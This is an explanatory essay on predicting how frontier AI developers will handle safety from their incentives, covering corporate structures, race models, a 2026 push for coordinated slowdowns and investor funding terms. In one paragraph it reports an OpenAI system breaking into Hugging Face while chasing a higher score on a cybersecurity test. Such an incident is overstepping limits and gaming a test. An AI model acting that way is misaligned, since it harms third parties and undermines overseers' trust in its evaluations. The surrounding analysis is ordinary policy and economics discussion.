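# Predicting how AI companies will behave from their incentives

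## What it means to predict a company's conduct from its incentives

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX are the best-known American ones. Each has made safety commitments, which are public promises to do, or not do, something to limit harm from its models. Most of these commitments are not legally enforceable, and outsiders see little of how executives make decisions. Officials, customers and job applicants therefore often look at who funds a company, who can dismiss its chief executive, how close its rivals are and who buys from it, and infer whether it will keep its commitments once doing so becomes expensive.

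Economists routinely predict what firms will do from their incentives, which does not require knowing what executives are thinking. But people can also use incentives to explain, after the fact, anything a company does. An analyst who would explain a model's delay as protecting the company's reputation, and its release as chasing revenue, has not predicted either one.

### The steps, and an example

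A usable prediction starts from one decision, narrow enough that somebody has to make it by a certain date. An analyst might ask whether Anthropic will release a given model in March or in April, rather than whether it will "be responsible", which is too vague. The analyst then lists everyone who can make or block that decision, and writes down what each would gain or lose from each option. A chief executive, a board and a chip supplier are listed separately because they may want quite different things. The list covers beliefs as well as money and position, since a director who thinks AI could kill a great many people loses something by a careless release even if the share price never moves. The analyst uses the list to infer what those with the power to decide will do, and records that as a prediction, along with the observation that would count against it.

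Critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did something close to this last step. Not For Private Gain's *November update* named five indicators to track over the following year as signs of whether OpenAI was using its new structure to advance its charitable mission. Anyone can check these indicators, and they could show that OpenAI was not doing so.

Suppose Anthropic has a new model ready and its testers ask for one more month to check whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, can grant or refuse the month, and the board can overrule him. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months. That is about $5.6 billion a month, growing by about 13% a month. Customers would keep paying for the existing models during a delay, so the revenue at risk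 would be the growth. If all the growth came from new models and the delay set it back by a month, Anthropic would lose roughly $0.7 billion in the first month.

That is about half of one percent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz reported Anthropic had on hand. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counted $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, but a month of lost growth would hardly change the company's ability to pay. The delay could cost more if customers left for a rival and stayed there. It could also cost more if it caused Anthropic to miss a revenue target. Google, one of Anthropic's main backers, can tie $30 billion of funding to such targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), so a missed target might cost far more than the month's sales. Anthropic would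 have to weigh these losses against the harm that a release that went wrong could do, and the lawsuits, new regulation and resignations that could follow.

We might then predict that Anthropic will take the month its testers asked for if no rival has released a stronger model in the past few weeks, and will release on schedule if one has. A hurried release when no rival had released a stronger model would count against the prediction, as would a delay while a rival was taking customers. In practice, it is harder to know when the prediction applies, because outsiders seldom learn that testers have asked for more time.

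At OpenAI the sums might look similar, but the list of people to consider would be longer, because it would include the members of the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that the committee may halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

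### Legal forms and owners

A nonprofit has no stockholders. It may earn a surplus but must spend it on its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can take its directors to court if they spend it otherwise. An ordinary corporation belongs to its stockholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies incorporate, its directors may consider employees or the public only so far as this advances the stockholders' financial interests, according to *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don’t Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026), the law firm Cooley's note on a recent ruling.

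Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people its conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. This duty is hard to enforce. Directors owe no duty to members of the public on account of that benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a company listed on a national stock exchange, 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A director meets the duty by making an informed, disinterested decision that is not so bad that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

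A Delaware judge first ruled on these duties on 29 July 2026. The dispute concerned a financing that would take investors from about 25% of a company to nearly 85%, and the judge dismissed the stockholders' claims. They had complained mainly that the directors failed to test the market for a better price, and had not challenged the balancing as a whole. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, concluded that disinterested and informed boards should have significant protection and flexibility. (The three are partners at Wilson Sonsini, which advised Anthropic on its stock market listing.) Directors may use that flexibility to give up profit for safety or to decide that the balance favours an early release. The legal form therefore gives a board more options but is little help in predicting which it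 will choose, so the analyst has to ask who picks the directors.

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent is Alphabet. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary publicly traded corporations, and founders hold most of the votes at both. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, took over his AI company xAI. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

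OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation in the recapitalisation of October 2025, which gave all its investors ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, then held 26%, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held 47%. The Foundation appoints every director and can replace them at any time, so its power over the board is much larger than its stake. OpenAI remains private. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported that its chief executive thought 2026 an "ill-advised moment" to go public.

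Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, did go public, selling shares at $83 each in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It separated ownership from control more thoroughly than OpenAI did. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects a majority of the board through a single share with no claim on profits. A second share, also with no claim on profits, gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Amazon and Google hold mainly non-voting stock, and public investors split the remaining votes.

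As a side effect, Anthropic's listing lowered the stake shareholders need to sue over how its directors balance competing interests. At $83 a share, they need about 24,100 shares, worth $2 million. OpenAI's shareholders need 2% of the company, which is about $10 billion based on the $130 billion value OpenAI gave the Foundation's stake in 2025.

### How hard a commitment is to undo

An executive's statement in an interview or blog post is the easiest commitment to abandon, since they can withdraw it the next day. A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which safeguards it will apply if its models have dangerous capabilities. It is a little harder to abandon because outsiders can compare versions, but the company's leaders can rewrite it without anyone's consent. To change a contract, a company needs the other party's agreement, or enough money to break it. However, usually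 only that other party can enforce the contract, and some of the contracts that matter most to a frontier developer push it to seek revenue, as Google's funding terms may.

A charter term is harder still to change, because directors must propose the change and stockholders must then approve it. A law is the hardest to change, because a company can lobby against it but cannot repeal it. OpenAI's commitments to Delaware's attorney general fall somewhere between a contract and a law, since the other party is a public official.

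The ranking is rough, and charter terms are weaker than they sound. Delaware once required a supermajority of stockholders to approve giving up public benefit status, but Cooley notes that the state abolished that requirement in 2020. A simple majority is now enough unless a company's own charter requires more. At Anthropic, the founders' single share could supply that majority, but the board, most of which the trust elects, would first have to propose the change.

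A company's most durable commitment may demand less of it than commitments that are easier to drop. Anthropic's charter commits it to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good, and nearly any release date is consistent with that purpose. A safety framework that names a capability and a safeguard forbids much more and is much easier to drop. If incentives drive conduct, reversals (documented changes that remove, weaken or fail to carry out an earlier safety commitment) should be concentrated among promises that are specific and easy to undo, so frameworks are the obvious place to look for them.

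### Ordinary profit-maximisers, or something else

Hermle argued in *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, a July 2024 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, that outsiders should treat frontier developers like any other profit-maximising company. Hermle reasoned that a developer that cares about safety must stay at the frontier to keep working with the most capable models and to attract the best researchers. This takes enormous computing power, which only large technology companies and, to a lesser extent, large investors can pay for, and they want returns. They will not invest billions in a developer that might withhold a finished model for altruistic reasons when they could fund a less scrupulous rival or build a model themselves. So even a developer whose founders care most about safety must behave as if it cared about profit, or lose its place to one that does.

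Hermle concluded that charters and frameworks will hold only until they become costly, and that a developer's policy work deserves the same suspicion as lobbying. Hermle did not claim that profit and safety always conflict. Reliable models sell better, and technical safety research often improves the product.

The opposing view is that founders' beliefs and company structure make some developers different. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, Fried and Reiter (2026) describe OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that raise billions from investors and then let mission guardians, whom the investors did not choose, decide how much profit to give up. They worry that guardians may give up too much as well as too little. Both sides cite the events of November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman and reinstated him after some 700 of 770 employees threatened to leave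 for Microsoft. Hermle argues that the reinstatement showed who held power. Fried and Reiter emphasize the dismissal, which nearly wiped out the investors and which a board devoted to profit would have had little reason to attempt.

Founders' personal stakes are not enough to predict a company's conduct either. Each of Anthropic's co-founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Each holds about 240 million shares and would still keep some $4 billion at the listing price, and a higher price would also give them more to donate. Mowshowitz, reading the same filing, thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

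The two views predict the same thing for many decisions, but they differ on costly delays that no customer or regulator would have asked for. Hermle's argument implies that such delays should be very rare at any developer that stays at the frontier.

The weakest premise in such predictions is that investors will fund only companies that maximise profit. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) pointed out that markets select firms that make a profit, whether or not it is the largest possible. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads chosen at random, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist can say which road will still carry traffic without knowing why any traveller took it. This prediction is about the survivors as a group, and because there are only a handful of frontier developers, it is a poor guide to what one of them will do next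 month.

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, went further and built a model in which profit-maximisers are the firms least likely to last. A firm starts with capital y, accumulates random earnings X(t) and pays out W(t), so that its capital at time t is

Y(t) = y + X(t) − W(t),

and it fails when Y(t) reaches zero. Because extra capital brings diminishing returns, an owner who maximises the expected discounted sum of payouts lets capital grow only to some level b* and pays out everything above it. The cushion never gets thicker than b*, and given enough time a run of losses will almost surely exhaust it. An owner who steadily pays out less than the firm earns on average has a positive chance of surviving for ever.

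Investors may fund such an owner too. Let y be the firm's starting capital, k the start-up money it cannot recover, and V(y) what its future payouts would be worth today, on average, if the owner maximised profit. Each dollar raised then returns V(y)/(y + k), and the best choice of y maximises this ratio. If the largest ratio exceeds the market rate of return, the owner can give investors the market rate and use the difference for other ends. If the two are equal, only profit-maximisers get funding, and Hermle's premise holds.

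Anthropic's listing suggests that a company has some room to pursue aims other than profit. Investors bought a record $81.3 billion of stock without insisting on the power to enforce profit, although the company had warned that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". They may simply have expected the founders to pursue profit anyway. Founder control is also fairly common. Lichtenberg cites figures showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

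The model applies only partly to AI. Dutta and Radner's survivors last because they hold cash back, whereas a company that spends money on a month of testing no longer has it. Their firms' earnings also don't depend on what rivals do. Alchian had already noted that success is relative to actual competitors, so the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs. A developer well ahead of its rivals can spend a month on testing and stay ahead, but one that is level with them may fall behind. Economists model this second situation as a race in which developers trade safety for a better chance of finishing first.

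## How competition between developers affects safety

Mathematical models of the trade-off between speed and safety, which economists call race models, go back at least to 2013, two years before OpenAI was founded. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish.

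A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards its rivals. A team with e = 0 does not mind who builds the AI, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

### How much safety a lead buys

Suppose every team can see how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − D. The best it can do is to go just below, so overtaking is worth about s − D. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s and the second team gets 1 − e in that case, so staying behind is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking pays if

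s − D > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader can therefore be as safe as D/e without tempting the second team to overtake. It has no reason to go lower, since it would win anyway and would only add risk. As safety cannot exceed 1, the leader chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the probability of disaster is 0.7. If e is 0.5 instead, the leader's safety rises to 0.6 and the probability of disaster falls to 0.4. The leader's own capability does not appear in the formula, so a highly capable team is as dangerous as a less capable one with the same lead and the same e.

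This is the safest outcome possible in the model, but when e is below 1, worse outcomes are also possible. If the second team takes no precautions, the leader has to cut its safety to D to stay ahead, whatever e is, and then neither team gains by changing its choice. With a lead of D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the probability of disaster could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7.

To find the average risk, suppose each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 1. The n capabilities divide that interval into n + 1 gaps with an average length of 1/(n + 1), and the lead is one of these gaps. With e = 1 the leader's safety equals its lead, so the average risk is 1 − 1/(n + 1). That is 2/3 with two teams, 3/4 with three and 5/6 with five, which matches the paper's general formula. The risk is lower if capabilities vary more, because skimping on precautions then rarely decides who wins. If capabilities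 range from 0 to 4 while safety still runs from 0 to 1, the average risk with two teams falls from 67% to 23%.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can make the race more dangerous. They compared teams that know everyone's capability with teams that know only their own and teams that do not know even that. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

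| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In every column, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. But with e = 0.5, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own, so the paper's summary, that danger grows the more the teams know, is too simple. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when each knows only its own capability and capabilities vary a lot. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

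Frontier developers can try one another's released AI models, so they are closest to the bottom row. For that row, the model makes the usable prediction that a developer's precautions should shrink as its lead shrinks, whatever its executives believe about the danger. The earlier prediction that Anthropic would release on schedule if a rival had just released a stronger model rests on the same reasoning.

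### More developers, and why they race at a loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competition based on firms' resources instead of their capability. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of what the paper calls doom but slows the firm down. Being first is enormously valuable, and doom harms every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

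If more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then tends to arrive sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does. Beyond a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms still race. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the paper's three authors work, Dziuda explained that a catastrophe caused by a rival would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

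A firm can have reason to race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose, for illustration, that a safe win is worth 10 to the firm, a catastrophe is worth −100, and the chance of catastrophe is 20% whoever wins. The firm's expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 if it gets there first, and −20 if a rival does. Both are worse than the 0 it gets if nobody builds AGI, but if somebody is going to build it, the firm is better off by 8 if it gets there first.

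Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety staff in September 2026, wrote that many safety researchers he knew felt their companies were trapped in a race and that if they stopped, less conscientious people would take their place, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). If so, an executive can sincerely warn that AI may kill people and still spend billions building it. Such warnings are therefore weak evidence that a company will slow down on its own. They are better evidence that it would accept a rule binding everyone, which is how Bueno de Mesquita interprets AI executives' calls for regulation.

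The effect of more money on safety also depends on the critical number of firms. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up arrival. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it also makes the outcome safer, because they can do more safety work while moving faster, but when there are more, it makes the outcome more dangerous. Nobody has measured whether the industry is above or below the critical number, which we would need to know to tell whether a developer's latest funding round is good or bad for safety.

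Gan (2026) models a similar race numerically in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each developer decides how much of its computing power to use to make models more capable during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any developer destroys the value of all of them. If they survive, arriving earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize.

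A racing developer accepts one more month of delay only if the month lowers the cumulative hazard (a measure of the total risk over the period) by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ a measure of how much a head start improves the odds, and π the prize's share of what the whole industry will be worth. A rule binding all the developers together would accept the month for a reduction of only r. It has to count the whole hazard, and it cannot improve one developer's odds at another's expense. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the racing developer's threshold is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%, which is 33 times the threshold under the common rule.

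Three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6%. The chance is 53% with two racing developers and 81% with four or five.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that the racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The figures are therefore not forecasts, and the model cannot show that real developers race this hard, because it assumes they do. It does show that impatience and indifference to other companies' losses would not be enough to explain such a race. Without the contest for the prize, developers in the model would take 55 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 12%.

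### When a promise to go slower pays

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm can gain by committing to more safety and less speed. If its competitors believe the commitment, they slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Competitors who expect the firm to break its promise have no reason to slow down, so a contract or charter term that limited the firm's speed would do more to slow them than a promise in a blog post.

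Gan is less hopeful. When one developer slows down a little, its rivals become more likely to win. This gives them more to lose from a catastrophe, which is a reason for caution, but it may also make an extra month's lead worth more to them. They slow down too only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times what a developer keeps if it loses, where N is the number of developers. Otherwise they speed up. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three developers the prize must be worth more than three times what a loser keeps, and with five, the number of well-known American frontier developers, more than fifteen times. In Gan's main example, which has three developers, rivals do slow down when one developer slows down by a larger amount, but they don't fully match it, and one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule would.

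Both papers conclude that a binding promise can help, but they differ on how much. The number of serious rivals matters most for prediction. A promise by one of two leading developers could change the other's conduct, but if there are five, the same promise might mostly put the company that made it at a disadvantage.

### Races that can stop

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a paper from the American policy research organisation RAND, models a race between two countries such as the United States and China. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. The country that gets AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the other has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both lose c because of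 the added danger.

Take A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25. If both countries are careful, each expects 6. A country that accelerates against a careful rival expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 = 8, minus c. If c = 1, that leaves 7, so it gains by accelerating. It also gains by accelerating if its rival does, since it loses c either way. Both therefore accelerate and get 5 each instead of 6. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected.

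If c = 3, a country facing a careful rival gets 6 by staying careful and only 5 by accelerating, so mutual care is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, because a country that believes its rival is accelerating will still accelerate. The problem has become one of trust. In general, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c,

and the two sides can hold each other to a careful pace if c is larger. A company's executives might reason in the same way, although RAND's model leaves companies out and assumes that governments direct them.

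Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found a similar division for companies that care only about profit. In their model, two firms continuously adjust their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits, but it can happen only when the more advanced firm has moved beyond what safety knowledge can handle. If the hazard is low, racing is the only stable pattern of the kind they study. If it is high, pacing is stable and racing is not. In pacing, the leader goes a certain distance beyond the safe point, then pauses until safety knowledge or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of hazard, both patterns are stable. Patience and faster progress in safety research favour pacing. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) contains a related result, that firms facing a high risk relative to profits prefer to stop if and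 only if their rivals stop.

Fudenberg and Koh also reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues on information. In their model, a firm that can temporarily hide its latest capabilities can build a lead before its rival responds, which makes cheating more attractive and pacing harder to sustain. The conclusions differ because the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose only once, so all they can learn from information is how close the race is, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see. Real developers revise their plans many times a year, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide here. It suggests that openness about unreleased AI models would help.

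### What the pessimistic results assume

Besides competition, the bleakest results require a large reward for being first, precautions that slow a developer down without benefiting it, and rivals that cannot make binding commitments or respond to one another. These assumptions fit AI companies to varying degrees.

The reward for being first may be smaller than it is in the models, because customers can switch to a better model that comes out later. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. Gan also considers a case in which every developer immediately publishes all its findings about making models more capable. No developer could get ahead, so they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, open releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

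Precautions may also bring in revenue. Armstrong and colleagues' model has no customers, but it is easy to add some. Suppose their payments make up a fraction b of the ground a team loses by being careful, so that its score is c − (1 − b)s. The same argument as before then gives

s = min(1, D/((1 − b)e)).

With a lead of 0.3, e = 1 and b = 0.5, the leader's safety rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the same increase it would get from doubling its lead. If customers made up the whole cost of precautions, even a team with no lead could be completely safe.

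A second version of RAND's model allows for income along the way. In each period AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and the countries then collect returns on the AI they already have. Each gets C if both are careful, while one that accelerates against a careful rival gets F. If each country has to stick to the pace it chooses at the start, mutual care is stable when

C − F > ((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c).

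With the earlier figures and c = 1, the last bracket equals 1. If AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in each period, a developer has to earn only 0.11 more per period from care than from acceleration. If the chance is one in two, the developer has to earn 1 more, nine times as much. If the model applies to companies, customers who pay extra for careful work can hold back a race while AGI seems distant, but they would have to pay far more once executives think it is close, as Amodei and other executives now say it is.

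Customers are unlikely to pay for every kind of precaution. A bank will pay for a model that does not leak its data or invent figures. It gains much less from a month of tests on whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, because most of that harm would fall on other people. Pressure from customers may therefore make products more reliable but do little to reduce developers' incentive to skimp on precautions against catastrophic risks.

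### A race to the top

Anthropic has long defended its place at the frontier by arguing that a developer that takes safety seriously and still succeeds commercially puts pressure on its rivals to do the same. Its executives call this a "race to the top". Officials and prospective employees compare the companies, so when one adopts a precaution, the others look careless until they adopt it too. In the terms of a race model, these observers reward developers for choosing a higher level of safety.

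The usual evidence that competition can spread safety practices is the adoption of safety frameworks. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta published a framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month. Within a year and a half, all of Anthropic's main American rivals had published at least a draft.

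The order of events fits the claim, but pressure from governments, which were asking for these documents throughout, could also explain it. Britain asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta and xAI published theirs just before or as the Paris summit opened, which looks more like meeting a deadline than following Anthropic's example. Anthropic may still have mattered, since governments find it easier to ask for something that a company has already shown to be possible.

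Publishing a framework also barely slows a developer down, so even developers in a race would have little reason to resist it. A harder test of Anthropic's claim is whether rivals matched the terms that could delay a release, and whether the leader kept them. The evidence on this is worse for the claim. OpenAI added a clause to its framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally.

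A safety-minded developer at the frontier also adds risk, because it is one more competitor. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with e = 1, going from two teams to three raises the average risk from 67% to 75%. A new entrant makes the world safer only if it improves its rivals' conduct enough to outweigh that increase. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious entrant can help, but they have in mind a public project designed to put safety ahead of speed, not a company that has to keep up with the frontier to attract customers and investors.

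Amodei has expressed doubt that competition would be enough to ensure safety. In a passage quoted in *From The Adolescence of Technology by Dario Amodei*, he wrote that learning to steer models has some commercial benefit, but that an intensifying race would make it harder to work on the risk of models acting on their own, and he thought legislation was the only solution.

### The 2026 attempt to slow down together

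In July 2026 an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare. Some OpenAI researchers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that pacing would need. More than 1,300 computer scientists eventually signed it.

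By September senior people at the companies were saying that voluntary slowdowns might be necessary. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as believing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Pachocki hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place.

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. ABC News reported that the essay made three main proposals. Every frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. The US government would consider antitrust waivers so that American companies could coordinate and set safety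 standards together. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, so that Chinese companies did not speed up while American ones held back.

Anthropic said it would carry out the first proposal on its own. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish their findings. Altman agreed the same day that developers needed to pace frontier development, and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote only that "Dario is right." Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also voiced support.

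Altman's reply is some of the best evidence for a race to the top, because a rival matched a specific commitment within hours without being legally required to. In a race model, though, a developer gives up little by making this commitment, because evaluators who watch and publish do not by themselves delay anything. They could still make pacing easier if they reported on unreleased models, because rivals would have less time to build the hidden leads that undermine pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

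Coordinating on speed is harder. American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to release models more slowly could look like such a restriction. Amodei therefore asked for a narrow waiver under which governments would permit the companies' safety talks without having to join them. Altman thought safety work could go ahead without waiting for one. Constantin pointed out that companies can't ask for such a waiver in the EU, which abolished individual exemptions in 2004. The EU's only informal safe harbour for standards agreed among competitors covers sustainability.

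Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, Associated Press, 2026). Companies do not break American antitrust law just by making the same decision separately, so the subscribers would have to show an agreement. But even a weak case gives company lawyers a reason to advise against joint talks and gives executives who never wanted to slow down a respectable excuse. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

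Critics suspect that the companies have other motives. Some think government intervention would mainly protect established developers' profits from newcomers. Others had dismissed earlier warnings as a way to build excitement about AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for possible stock market listings when Amodei wrote. The race models cannot settle this, because a developer that fears catastrophe and one that wants fewer competitors would both ask for a common rule, though on different terms. A developer that mainly wanted protection would favour licences and other costs that fall hardest on newcomers, while one that feared catastrophe should accept a limit on its own speed.

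No such limit has followed, though OpenAI shelved one model that month after it fell short in alignment tests. On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, since each developer still gains as much from speeding up as it did before.

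Audits could also reduce the risk by making developers do more safety work. In Gan's model, requiring all three developers to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. The chance would fall further, but the developers respond by raising the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing to serve customers. They can do this because the model leaves out revenue from customers. A real developer would have to find investors willing to pay for the chips.

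## How investors and the need for capital affect safety

Training frontier models costs far more than founders can pay, so developers depend on investors who expect a return. Investors seldom have a direct say in when a model is released, but they influence the decision through the terms of their funding and through how executives think they will react the next time the company needs money.

A threat to withhold money works only if the developer needs the money, cannot replace it on similar terms, and believes the investor would carry out the threat. Developers often doubt threats from investors who already own much of the company, because withholding money would reduce the value of those investors' own shares. An investor has the most power just before it pays, so a developer with two years of cash is freer to annoy its investors than one that is running out.

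### Funding paid in stages

Investors in risky companies often pay in instalments, each of which depends on the company reaching a milestone. Let F be the instalment, Δp the amount by which a delay lowers the chance of getting it, and r the cost, per dollar, of finding the money elsewhere or doing without it. The delay then costs the developer about

Δp × r × F

on top of any lost sales. Take the $30 billion that Google can tie to Anthropic's revenue targets, and suppose a month's delay to a model raised the chance of missing one by ten percentage points. If other investors would supply the same money on terms 5% worse, the delay would cost Anthropic an extra $150 million, much less than the $0.7 billion of lost growth estimated earlier. If no one else would, and Anthropic had to abandon projects worth half the sum, the extra cost would be $1.5 billion. Google's threat is therefore strong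 only when other investors have lost their enthusiasm. Anthropic blacked out the revenue targets in the contracts it published, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to missing one.

Some funding milestones do not depend on how fast a developer works. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest $5 billion in Anthropic at once and up to $20 billion later. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* explains that Amazon's credit facility opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity and expires thirty months after Anthropic's listing. Amazon has to meet these milestones, so a month of extra testing at Anthropic would not endanger the money.

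In a third form of financing, the chip maker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes from Anthropic instead of cash as rent for its chips. Rijo found that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and that Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. This reduces the financial pressure on Anthropic now but increases it when the debt falls due.

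### Funding that depends on a restructuring

An investor can also make its money conditional on a change in how the company is owned. OpenAI's investors did this twice. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for it back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025 the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but said it would cut its commitment to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025.

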